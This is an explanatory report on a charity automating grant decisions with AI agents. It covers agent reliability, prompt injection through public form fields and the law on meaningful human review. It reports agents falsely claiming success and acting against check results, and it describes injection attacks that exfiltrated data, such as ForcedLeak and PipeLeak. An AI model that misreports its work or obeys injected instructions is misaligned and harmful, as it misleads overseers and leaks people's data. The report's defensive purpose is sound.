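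When agents failed, they usually reported success. Shepard and Salimans found this in 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Often an agent had handled only part of a list but reported the whole job as done. The charity therefore can't rely on agents' reports of problems to find its wrong actions.

A second way of scoring the same benchmark separates unfinished work from broken rules. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the conditions for each task into objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails that it must not break, such as not emailing the wrong team. In July, Claude Fable 5, which handed about 18% of the tasks to an older model, completed 73% of the objectives but scored 48.6% once broken guardrails counted against it. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* showed Gemini 4 Neon completing 94%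 and scoring 79.3%. Broken guardrails lowered Fable's score by about a third and Neon's by about a sixth. Every guardrail holds at the start of a task, so an agent that does nothing can't break one. Some small, older models broke none, probably because they did very little.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

These gains are a serious argument for waiting. The best score rose from under 10% to over 50% in seven months, so the charity might expect next year's model to make few mistakes, and it could spend the money for checking on tenants instead.

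It is reasonable to expect better models to make fewer reading errors, such as confusing £1,900 with £1,150 in an untidy letter. They should also find more of the context that is hard to locate. When Shepard and Salimans gave agents hints about which functions to call and what values to look for, even small models passed about 80–100% of the tasks. This suggests that most failures occurred because the agents couldn't find their way through the systems, not because they couldn't carry out the steps. Newer models complete many of the tasks without hints.

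But benchmark scores don't measure what models do when the right answer isn't in the files. Shepard and Salimans required every task to have an outcome that a program could check, and kept subjective judgement to a minimum, which was reasonable because nobody can grade a task fairly without a right answer. A model could therefore score 100% and still have no way to decide some of the charity's cases. Suppose one Maria Santos has moved and changed her email address since her last grant. Her new submission gives a name that matches two records and contact details that match neither, so a model can't work out which record is hers, however well it reads the submission.

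A more capable model might notice the problem and ask. Huang and colleagues found that better-performing models tended to ask the simulated user more questions. In 9 of the 20 failures they examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not obtained all the information it needed. So capability also helps with missing context, if the workflow lets the agent stop and somebody answers. If the charity's workflow allows only "pay" or "refuse", even a model that recognises the ambiguity has to guess.

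Ambiguous instructions are harder still. The charity's rule against a second grant within twelve months doesn't say whether the period runs from the earlier application or the earlier payment, and only the trustees can say which they meant. A better model may choose one reading and apply it more consistently. If the trustees meant the other, this makes things worse, because every tenant for whom the two readings give different results gets the wrong decision.

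An agent can read a submission correctly and still take the wrong action. *HANDBOOK.md* describes agents that ran a required check, retrieved every fact they needed and then acted against the result. Better training may reduce such failures, but the paper recommends enforcing hard limits outside the model. Ordinary code can refuse a second payment on the same case regardless of the model's output, but it can't determine whether a tenant's hardship is "exceptional", if the charity's rules use that word.

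Suppose the agent acts wrongly on 40 of the charity's 1,000 monthly submissions, 30 through misreading and 10 because the file lacks a fact or the rule is unclear. A new model that misreads a tenth as often would cut the total to 13, a large improvement for tenants. But a person looking at the same files couldn't settle 10 of those 13 either. To correct them, a reviewer would have to phone the tenant for the missing fact or ask the trustees to clarify the rule.

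## Submissions that contain instructions

An agent can also take a wrong action because the person filling in the form wants it to. *Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. The text can be in a web page, an email or an attached letter. On the charity's form, it is most likely to be in the box headed "What has happened?".

Conventional software, when properly written, keeps commands separate from data, so nothing in a tenant's surname can make a payment program send money. A language model, however, receives the grant rules and the tenant's answer as one stream of text and has to infer from the words which parts are instructions. The charity can mark where the answer begins, but the mark is also text, and the model may still follow instructions the tenant wrote after it.

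Stricter instructions don't reliably fix this. The security company Tenable (2025) built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and gave it restrictive instructions. Simple prompt injection still got sensitive data out of it.

A public form lets anyone exploit this weakness under a false name, without an account, as often as they like. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a security company's account of an attack by email, advises builders not to let just anyone trigger an agent. The charity can't follow that advice, because its applicants are strangers.

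### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can control, and has some way to send data out.

The charity's agent meets all three. Suppose someone uses an application's free-text field to tell the model to look up other tenants and include their details in its reply. The model can search the case system, because it has to check for earlier grants, and it emails every applicant. Its reply could therefore give a stranger the names, incomes and arrears of hundreds of people, without anyone at the charity opening a message or clicking a link.

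The same submission can do much less harm if the model can't reach other people's records. The charity still needs to know about earlier grants, but ordinary code can search for them and return only "yes" or "no". The model then sees only that answer and what the attacker has just sent. This makes cases like the two Maria Santoses harder, because a member of staff would sometimes have to compare several records to find the right one.

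Deleting the free-text box would not remove all the untrusted text, because the name and address fields and the attachments can also contain any words. The charity would have to limit the model to tick boxes, dates and numbers that ordinary code has already checked. Nobody could then write the model an instruction, but a tenant also couldn't explain that her employer had closed, and the charity would have little need for a model to read the answers.

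The third option is to restrict how data can leave the system. Allowing the agent to email only the address on the submission prevents some misdirected mail, but it doesn't stop an attacker, because the address on a malicious submission is the attacker's own. The charity also has to restrict the content, for example by sending a standard letter and having ordinary code fill in the blanks from that one case. Data can also leak through the program that shows the model's reply to staff if it loads pictures from outside websites, because its requests for those pictures can carry data.

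These conditions apply only to leaks. An agent with no access to other records and no email could still follow an instruction to recommend a grant, so the charity also needs limits on payments.

### Leaks that researchers have demonstrated

Security companies have demonstrated leaks through forms on two widely used platforms, but they sell products for protecting agents and benefit when customers are alarmed. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary on an earlier Zenity demonstration, expresses an instinctive suspicion of such reports because so many are overhyped, but calls that one "sobering reading". The platform vendors' responses are better evidence that the flaws were real, since a company has little reason to patch a flaw that doesn't exist.

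Noma Security reported the first of these leaks, ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it that September. The leak involved Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, and Web-to-Lead, a form that companies put on their websites so that potential customers ("leads") can send their details straight into the customer database. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, and gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws.

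Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the agent answered and also followed the instructions, which could make it send customer data, such as leads' email addresses, to an outside server. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses should have prevented this, but it included an expired domain, which the researchers bought for about five dollars. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) called the attack a classic case of his three conditions.

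Salesforce accepted the finding and told Infosecurity Magazine that it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The published accounts describe a demonstration and name no victims. But the magazine's article, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, advises customers to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions, which is sensible because somebody else could have found the flaw before Noma did.

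Capsule Security published two more findings on 15 April 2026. It launched a product for blocking unsafe agent actions at the same time, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). One finding, ShareLeak, concerned Copilot Studio agents that process forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), text in an ordinary field such as "comments" could override an agent's instructions and make it email out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

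Microsoft accepted this finding too and listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520, an entry that MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates to 22 January. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), which reproduces the fields of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as "not exploited" and gives its severity as 7.5. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems, so customers didn't have to do anything.

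Claw Times (2026) claims that this fix did not fully prevent the leak, but the evidence is weak. The article calls the patch four months old but dates it to 15 January, three months before the article was published. CSO Online reports that data leaked even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged suspicious behaviour, but does not say that this happened after the patch. If it happened during Capsule's original test, it shows only that the earlier safeguard failed.

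Capsule's other finding, PipeLeak, again involved a public lead form and Agentforce. When an employee asked the agent to review a lead, it followed instructions in the submission to collect many other leads' records and email them out. Capsule carried out this attack as a demonstration, and the reports mention no real theft. Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data left "configuration-specific", since customers could have required a person to approve the email. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce's point is fair for customers who knew about the setting and turned it off, but much weaker for those who kept the defaults.

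It therefore matters whether Salesforce has changed the default. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce "remediated the specific scenario described" and switched on human confirmation by default for emails that agents send. CSO Online calls the control optional, and TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) reports only that Salesforce addressed the issue and emphasised human-in-the-loop configurations. All three accounts could be true if Salesforce changed the default in response to Capsule, but a second-hand report isn't enough for a customer to rely on. The charity could check by asking a test agent to send an email and seeing whether it waits for confirmation.

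In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, another leak through Web-to-Lead forms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that it bypassed Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce's patches enforced after ForcedLeak. Customers who had installed all of those patches were therefore still vulnerable to the same kind of form. Zenity's test took company names and deal sizes, but the method could have been used to request anything the agent's search tool could reach. Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August, about two months after Zenity reported it.

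### Keeping the applicant's words away from the tools

The ForcedLeak patch blocked one way of sending data out, but the agent still read text from strangers while it had access to the whole database. Another approach is to assume that some injected instructions will work on the model, and to limit what it can do when they work. The grant form could apply this approach as follows.

1. A model with no tools reads the submission. It can't search the case system, send an email or open a web page.
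2. This model fills in a fixed set of fields. Income and arrears are numbers, the reason for hardship comes from a short list, and each piece of evidence is "present" or "missing". Ordinary code rejects anything else.
3. Ordinary code, or a second model that never sees the applicant's words, looks up earlier grants and applies the rules to those fields.
4. Ordinary code sends a standard letter to the applicant. It also caps the payment and pays only the account on that case.
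5. Throughout, the workflow labels every value that came from the submission, and everything made from those values. Before each action, code checks the labels against a written policy.

The second step relies on a format check, which can at least guarantee that the income field holds a number, and a number can't contain an instruction to search for other tenants. If the first model instead summarised the tenant's story for a second model with tools, the attacker's instruction might survive in the summary.

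The labels in the fifth step are a form of *information-flow control*, a computer security method that restricts where data can go based on where they came from. Suppose a tenant uses the free-text box to ask for the decision to go to her sister, and gives her sister's email address. The address is labelled as coming from untrusted text, and the policy doesn't allow a value with that label to determine a new recipient, so the workflow stops and a person decides. The labels could also help that person see which parts of a proposed email came from the applicant.

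Labels spread to nearly everything in a grant case, including the amount of the grant, because nearly everything derives from the submission. A policy that blocked every labelled value would block every payment, so the charity has to specify which labelled values may be used for which actions. Mistakes in these rules can leak data or stop legitimate work.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks the origin of each value and checks it against security policies before every tool call. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, this system completed 77% of the tasks with its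 security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

That is a modest drawback, but it may be different for the charity. AgentDojo's users make varied requests, while the grant workflow does the same few things 1,000 times a month, which makes its steps easier to fix in advance. But grant decisions can depend on the kind of story that typed fields leave out. If the list of reasons has no entry for a tenant who gave up work to look after her brother, the model must choose "other", and staff have to read what she wrote. If 80 applicants a month needed this and each took ten minutes, the charity would spend more than thirteen hours a month on it.

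The design also can't ensure that the fields are accurate. An attacker might get the first model to mark a missing letter as "present" or record a false income. The ability to falsify income this way adds little risk, since anyone can type a false figure into the form. Falsified evidence fields matter more, because the charity relies on the model to report what a document shows.

### Filters or fewer capabilities

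Many vendors rely on filters instead. A filter is usually another model that examines incoming text or a proposed action and blocks what looks like an attack. Its advantage is that the agent keeps all its abilities. Microsoft says that it continues to deploy mitigations against prompt injection in Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Capsule's product is a filter that evaluates each action in context and can block it before it finishes.

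Willison objects that a filter that catches 95% of attacks isn't good enough for security. An attacker can submit the grant form repeatedly with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 50 would give a 92% chance. One success could let the attacker take every record the agent can reach. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter may block the same trick every time, but attackers can change their wording after each failure.

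In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of those defences. A filter's score on a fixed list of old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would protect tenants' data from a determined attacker.

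In December 2026 the security company Cato Networks published three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich describes in *ReLeak* (2026). The attacker sent an email instead of filling in a form, but the weakness was the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against injected text stopped none of the three. Microsoft has since patched them, and Cato knew of no affected customers. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* covers another Copilot leak, in which a safeguard worked on the model's finished reply, but the data had left while the reply was still appearing on the screen.

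None of these demonstrations has a confirmed victim, which is a reason not to exaggerate the danger. But this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the stolen data would leave through an email or web request that the system allowed, and a victim might never notice. Researchers looking for flaws, rather than the organisations using the software, found these leaks.

A better reply is that removing a capability can fail too. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses was supposed to close an exit, and both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed got around it. One of Cato's three methods escaped from a part of Copilot that Microsoft had meant to isolate from the network. Anthropic's design for preventing leaks through Claude's web-fetching tool impressed Willison himself, until Ayush Paul found a hole in it. But these measures all restricted a capability that the agent still had in some form. If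 an agent has no connection to the case system, an attacker has no restriction to get around. Even when a restriction in ordinary code is flawed, programmers can find and close the specific gap, but nobody has a comparable way to repair a model's tendency to follow text that it should only read.

How much an organisation loses by removing capabilities depends on what the agent is for. People buy Copilot to answer questions about their email, so Microsoft can't remove its access to that email and has to rely on filters and on restricting the ways data can leave. The grant workflow needs only a few actions, which the charity can list before it publishes the form. The charity can remove the model's access to other tenants' records and its freedom to compose emails, and still pay most grants automatically.

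The charity could still add a filter, but the workflow should send flagged submissions to a member of staff rather than refuse them automatically. Honest applicants also write instructions, such as a tenant who asks the charity to disregard her first form because she made a mistake in it. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of submissions, automatic refusal would turn away about ten tenants a month because of how they wrote.

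## When a human has really taken part in a decision

A staff member who receives a flagged submission can help the applicant only if she can change what happens next. *Meaningful human involvement* is review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. On the grant form, the reviewer needs to see the payslip as well as the income figure the model took from it. She has to know the charity's rules, including the trustees' note about backdated benefits, and have enough time to apply them. If she disagrees with the model, the workflow must follow her decision.

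Clicking a prompt doesn't meet this definition by itself. The workflow records "approved" whether the clerk read the tenant's letters or just clicked to clear the queue.

A right to complain afterwards is also different, because the decision has already taken effect and the applicant has to start the review. Suppose the faulty twelve-month rule turns away 50 eligible tenants a month and one in five complains. Staff correct those ten refusals, and the other 40 stand. Most of those 40 tenants could not have known that the charity had misapplied its own rule.

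General supervision means watching the system as a whole. A manager who checks the weekly totals might notice a jump in refusals and switch the workflow off, which could stop a fault that affects many people. But if the agent confused the two Maria Santoses, the totals would barely change.

### EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule covers fixed "if this, then that" automation as well as AI. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

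It is debatable whether refusing a small grant is "similarly significant", but £600 can determine whether a tenant keeps her home. If the refusal does count as significant, a charity in the EU would struggle to find an exception. A tenant facing eviction can't freely consent, a hardship grant is not usually part of a contract, and few charities are covered by a law that authorises automated refusals. A person would therefore have to take a real part in each refusal.

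Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define when a human has really taken part in a decision. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and it gave her only general information, arguing that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say that a person had decided but be unable to explain the score, and the agency could explain the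 score but would have no duty under Article 22 to do so.

An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by adding an employee after the step that determines the result. But under the ruling, not every score that an employee consults counts as a decision. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and it set no percentage for other situations.

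The EU has not changed Article 22, but a proposal to do so is pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would reword the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition that has limited exceptions, and could make human intervention a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), member states' first compromise appeared to drop the change.

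The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft from May 2026, kept the rule worded as a right. Its explanatory text added that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. This would give lenders and shops more freedom than the 2018 guidelines' stricter reading of "necessary", but it would do little for a charity whose grants don't depend on a contract.

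The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but Rijo (2026) stresses in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that none of it is law yet. On 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin wrote in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) that the negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position.

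Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty generally requires someone to review every case, so a system could comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that are solely automated under the GDPR.

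The high-risk list covers several uses of online forms, such as sorting job applications, deciding school admissions, judging creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. A charity giving away its own money probably falls outside it. If a local council paid the charity to run a public hardship scheme, the same workflow could count as high-risk, because the list includes systems used on behalf of public authorities. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and assessing a tenant's finances probably counts as profiling. A charity that used a general-purpose agent for a high-risk task could take on the legal duties of the system's maker.

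None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment it adopted on 29 June 2026 (date from Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count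 as meaningful involvement.

Organisations no longer need one of the old exceptions to make most automated decisions with significant effects, but Article 22C requires them to provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. People whose cases nobody reviewed therefore now rely mainly on the right to complain afterwards.

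A charity in the UK could thus automate many refusals that a charity in the EU could not. Article 22B still strictly limits decisions based even partly on health data or the other sensitive categories. If a tenant writes that her husband broke her arm, and the model takes the injury into account in refusing her, the charity needs her explicit consent or a specific legal ground. Which rule applies can therefore depend on what each tenant writes in the free-text box.

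The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about these articles from 31 March to 29 May. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning that covers conclusions and outcomes, so a charity may be making decisions at steps it regards as mere sorting. The ICO said in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that it would publish a conclusive impact assessment with the final guidance. Neither appears to have come out by December 2026, and the draft may change.

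California has the most explicit test of whether a reviewer has really taken part in a decision. Under the state privacy agency's regulations, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test in a significant decision about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare, the business must generally give notice in advance and let people opt out. It can sometimes offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of the opt-out. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. California's privacy law generally covers for-profit businesses, so it wouldn't bind the charity, but the charity could use the test to check its own reviews.

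### The ICO's report on agents

In January 2026 the ICO published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, which deals with agents more directly than any of these laws. The report contains what the ICO calls "early thoughts", not formal guidance, and uses four scenarios to explore how organisations might adopt agents over the next two to five years.

It states firmly that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems, even when those agents choose their own steps.

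The ICO is also concerned that organisations will define purposes too broadly so that an agent can handle open-ended tasks. "Manage hardship applications" could cover almost anything the grant agent might do with a tenant's data, including searching for her photographs. A reviewer who knows only that purpose would struggle to say that the agent had exceeded it. A narrower purpose, such as "Check income, arrears and earlier grants against the rules", gives the reviewer something to compare the agent's actions with.

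Agents could also rapidly automate more complex tasks, increasing the number of automated decisions. On the grant form, the model might first extract income figures, then judge whether a letter proves hardship, and later choose whom to refuse. Each change could seem minor to staff, but together they would leave no decision for a person to make. The ICO says that design choices, such as which databases and tools an agent can reach, affect how the law applies and how people exercise their rights.

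The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published separate guidance on consumer law and AI agents in March. Gray and Lethaby (2026), in *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future*, treat it as a companion to the ICO's draft on automated decisions, and observe that both regulators see benefits in AI but stress managing its risks. The CMA guidance matters more to firms that sell to consumers than to a charity that makes grants.

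### Who answers for an error

Suppose the charity uses one firm's agent, the agent sends submissions to a second firm's model, and a third firm hosts the form. The charity is the controller. A *processor* is an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. Each organisation's role depends on what it actually does with the data, but the roles would usually be as follows.

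| Organisation | Usual role | A failure it would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The charity | Controller | Publishing a form with an unnecessary health question |
| The agent's maker | Processor | Using submissions for something the charity didn't instruct |
| The model's maker | Sub-processor, hired by the agent's maker | Losing submissions through poor security |
| The form service | Processor | A security fault that lets strangers read stored submissions |

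Suppose the model misreads £1,150 on a payslip as £1,900, and the workflow refuses the tenant a grant. She should complain to the charity, because it chose to decide grants this way and the GDPR makes it responsible for the data's accuracy. The charity can't send her to the model's maker instead.

The charity may also have trouble passing on the cost. A processor is liable for damage under the GDPR only if it breaks a duty the law places on processors, or acts outside the controller's lawful instructions. If a model misreads a payslip while doing what the charity asked, the processor may have done neither. The charity would then depend on its contract with the agent's maker, and software contracts often limit what the seller has to pay. If the charity and a processor are both responsible for the same damage, the tenant can claim the full amount from either, and the charity and the processor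 can settle their shares between themselves.

The agent's maker needs the charity's authorisation before it sends submissions to another firm, such as the model's maker, and is liable to the charity if that firm fails to meet its data protection duties. If the model's maker keeps the submissions to train its own products, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself.

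Responsibility is less clear for choices that an agent makes by itself. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a processor may choose technical details, such as which software to use, but the essential choices are reserved for the controller, including which data to collect, about whom, for how long and who may see them. An agent makes essential choices when it writes a compulsory health question or opens a spreadsheet to anyone with the link. The law can't hold the agent responsible, so responsibility falls on either the charity that let it choose or the firm whose product made a bad choice. The charity is more likely to be responsible if a manager could have read the design before publishing it. If the agent's maker had hidden the setting or promised that it was private, the charity would have a better claim against that firm. The ICO lists the division between controllers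 and processors in the supply chain for agents among the new risks, but doesn't say how to settle it.

A proposed amendment could help with bad defaults. The duty of data protection by design and by default now binds only the controller, although processors have their own security duties. The Council of the EU's May draft would extend the design duty to processors for the services they offer, while leaving the controller responsible for deciding the purpose and means of processing. A form service that made submissions public by default could then itself be breaking the law.

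### Four doubtful reviews

Suppose the charity saves up a month's refusals and one clerk approves all 400 in a working day of seven and a half hours. Even without breaks, she has just over a minute for each. If reading a submission and its letters takes ten minutes, the work would take about nine days. She doesn't have time to change outcomes, so these refusals are automated in substance, however qualified she is. The number alone doesn't prove this, because if all 400 applicants lived outside the charity's area, she could review each refusal properly by confirming the address in a minute. If she overturned none of them, that could mean either that the model was right or that she wasn't checking.

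**An officer who sees only the agent's summary** may have an hour for each case and full authority to reverse the agent. Suppose the summary gives the tenant's income as £1,900. Refusal is correct under the rules at that figure, and he can't discover that the payslip shows £1,150. He can catch a rule misapplied to the stated facts, such as backdated benefits counted as income when the summary mentions them, but not a wrong or missing fact, so his involvement isn't meaningful in a case that depends on one. He would also fail California's test, because he doesn't analyse the other relevant information. A link to the documents would fix this only if he had a reason to open them, and experiments show that reviewers often accept what a system suggests.

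**Some reviewers can delay a decision but not reverse it.** For example, a reviewer might see the full file and notice that the refusal belongs to the other Maria Santos, but only be able to hold the email for two days before the workflow sends it. She lacks the authority that both the EU guidelines and California's rules require of a reviewer. The delay is still useful if it brings the case to someone who can reverse the refusal. That person might provide the meaningful involvement if they also get the file and time to read it. A delay can also do harm, for example by holding up a payment until after an eviction hearing.

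**An agent that only ranks applicants.** An agent that ranks applicants can decide some applications even if staff make every award. Suppose the charity has 1,000 applicants and money for 300 grants, and staff read from the top of the list until the money runs out. If they reject 50 people along the way, they stop at number 350. The other 650 applicants get nothing because of their ranking, and nobody opens their submissions. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* supports treating the ranking as the decision for those applicants, although that case involved two organisations rather than one. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

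If staff read all 1,000 submissions before awarding anything and often departed from the ranking, the decisions would be theirs. The ranking could still influence them, and Article 22A requires that influence to be considered. A charity without the staff to read every submission could draw lots among eligible applicants. The draw would also be automated, but it wouldn't depend on a model's ranking.

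### Whether required review makes bad automation acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticised rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. His criticism can be set out in five steps.

1. Laws and policies let organisations use automated systems for serious decisions on condition that a person reviews the results.
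2. People generally can't do this review well. They miss the system's errors, and they sometimes override it when it is right.
3. The review therefore leaves in place much of the harm that justified requiring it.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the system look safe, and it moves blame for mistakes from the people who chose the system to the person reviewing its output.
5. So requiring review can bring into use bad systems that organisations would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

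The first step describes EU and UK law fairly well. Those laws also strengthen the argument, because they give people the specific rights to human intervention and to contest a decision only when the decision is solely automated. If a charity's weak review passes as meaningful, a refused tenant loses those rights, though she keeps her other data protection rights. She could then be worse off than if the charity had admitted that nobody reviewed her case.

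The second step is too general. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where the reviewer has no document that shows the right answer. A clerk with a payslip in front of her can see that £1,900 is wrong, and she is well placed to notice that two addresses don't match. But she may still miss these errors on her three-hundredth case, and some grant decisions, such as whether hardship is "exceptional", are closer to Green's examples.

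To decide whether to automate, the charity has to compare the agent and its reviewers together with the manual system they would replace. An imperfect check on the agent is better than none, but that doesn't show that the charity should automate. Suppose staff working by hand wrongly refused 25 tenants a month. If an agent wrongly refuses 40 and reviewers catch half of those, 20 tenants are still wrongly refused, slightly fewer than before. If the agent wrongly refuses 100 and reviewers again catch half, 50 are still wrongly refused, twice as many as under the old system, even though the reviewers are catching more mistakes.

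There is some evidence for the fourth step, at least for the claim that organisations overrate their own reviews. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO found many employers were likely relying on solely automated decisions without recognising it. Thirty employers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole economy. In a draft impact assessment of its new guidance, the ICO (2026) also reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding shows that these employers would have given up their systems if the law hadn't mentioned human review, which the last step of the argument depends on.

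Another defence of human review is that it has value apart from accuracy. A tenant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation before the charity turns her down, even if a model would reach the same answer. This is a good reason to have someone read her submission and be able to respond to it, but it doesn't justify review by the clerk with a minute per case, who doesn't hear her explanation.

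Green proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public gets a say on the plan. He doesn't conclude that organisations should remove the reviewers. His proposal answers most of the argument, because a reviewer's presence would no longer count in a system's favour without proof that she improves the results. Producing this evidence would take a small charity time and money, but wrongly refusing hundreds of tenants would be worse. The charity could begin with a trial on old applications whose correct outcomes it already knows.

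If the trial showed that reviewers seldom corrected wrong refusals, the charity should treat its refusals as automated. In the UK, it could tell tenants this and offer each one a fresh decision by someone with the full file. In the EU, where probably no exception applies, it would have to stop the workflow from refusing anyone until its staff had the time and information to decide.

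## Which actions need a person's approval

The grant workflow does more than issue refusals. If each of the 1,000 submissions led to five actions, such as saving a record, sending an acknowledgement and making a payment, staff would have 5,000 actions to approve. At ten minutes each, the charity would need more than five full-time reviewers, so it has to choose which actions a person checks, and when.

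### Where to put the check

When a manager reviews the form's design for approval, she can remove the health question, correct the twelve-month rule and restrict access to the spreadsheet that anyone can open, but she can't catch later misreadings. Her approval covers only the version she read, so the charity needs a new approval whenever somebody changes a question, a rule, a connected account or the model. A supplier may replace the model without anyone editing the form. If that happens, the charity should first test the new model on old applications.

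A clerk who has the full file when she approves a case can catch a misread payslip or a refusal meant for the other Maria Santos. But she reviews the case too late to stop the form from collecting data it didn't need. If she checks refusals against the agent's faulty version of the twelve-month rule, she will approve all 50 wrong ones. And if she approves a £400 payment once, the software may still send it twice without her noticing.

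The charity could instead let the workflow act provisionally. Suppose it sends a tenant a letter saying that it has read her income as £1,900 and plans to refuse her application, and a clerk makes the final decision a week later. The tenant knows her own wages, so she may catch an error that the clerk would miss. But someone who is ill or reads little English may not reply, and if the letter goes to the wrong Maria Santos, the disclosure can't be undone. Provisional action is safest for actions staff can fully undo, such as a payment scheduled for tomorrow.

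Involving a person only after a warning sign takes the least staff time. Such signs include two records that match one name, a bank account that has changed since the last grant, or text that looks like instructions to the model. This approach misses errors that look normal, such as the misread income of £1,900. Ordinary code should check for the signs rather than the agent, because agents in Zapier's tests usually reported success when they had failed.

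When one step feeds the next, an early check can save more than a late one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this as a scheduling problem. After each step, either the agent continues or the user checks its work, and a user who finds an error must go back through every step since the last check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 participants in that research preferred checks along the way to a single one at the end. The 2025 model minimises the user's time and ignores harm to anyone else, but the same reasoning applies to Maria Santos, because checking the record match would have prevented everything that followed from it.

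### Sorting the actions of the grant workflow

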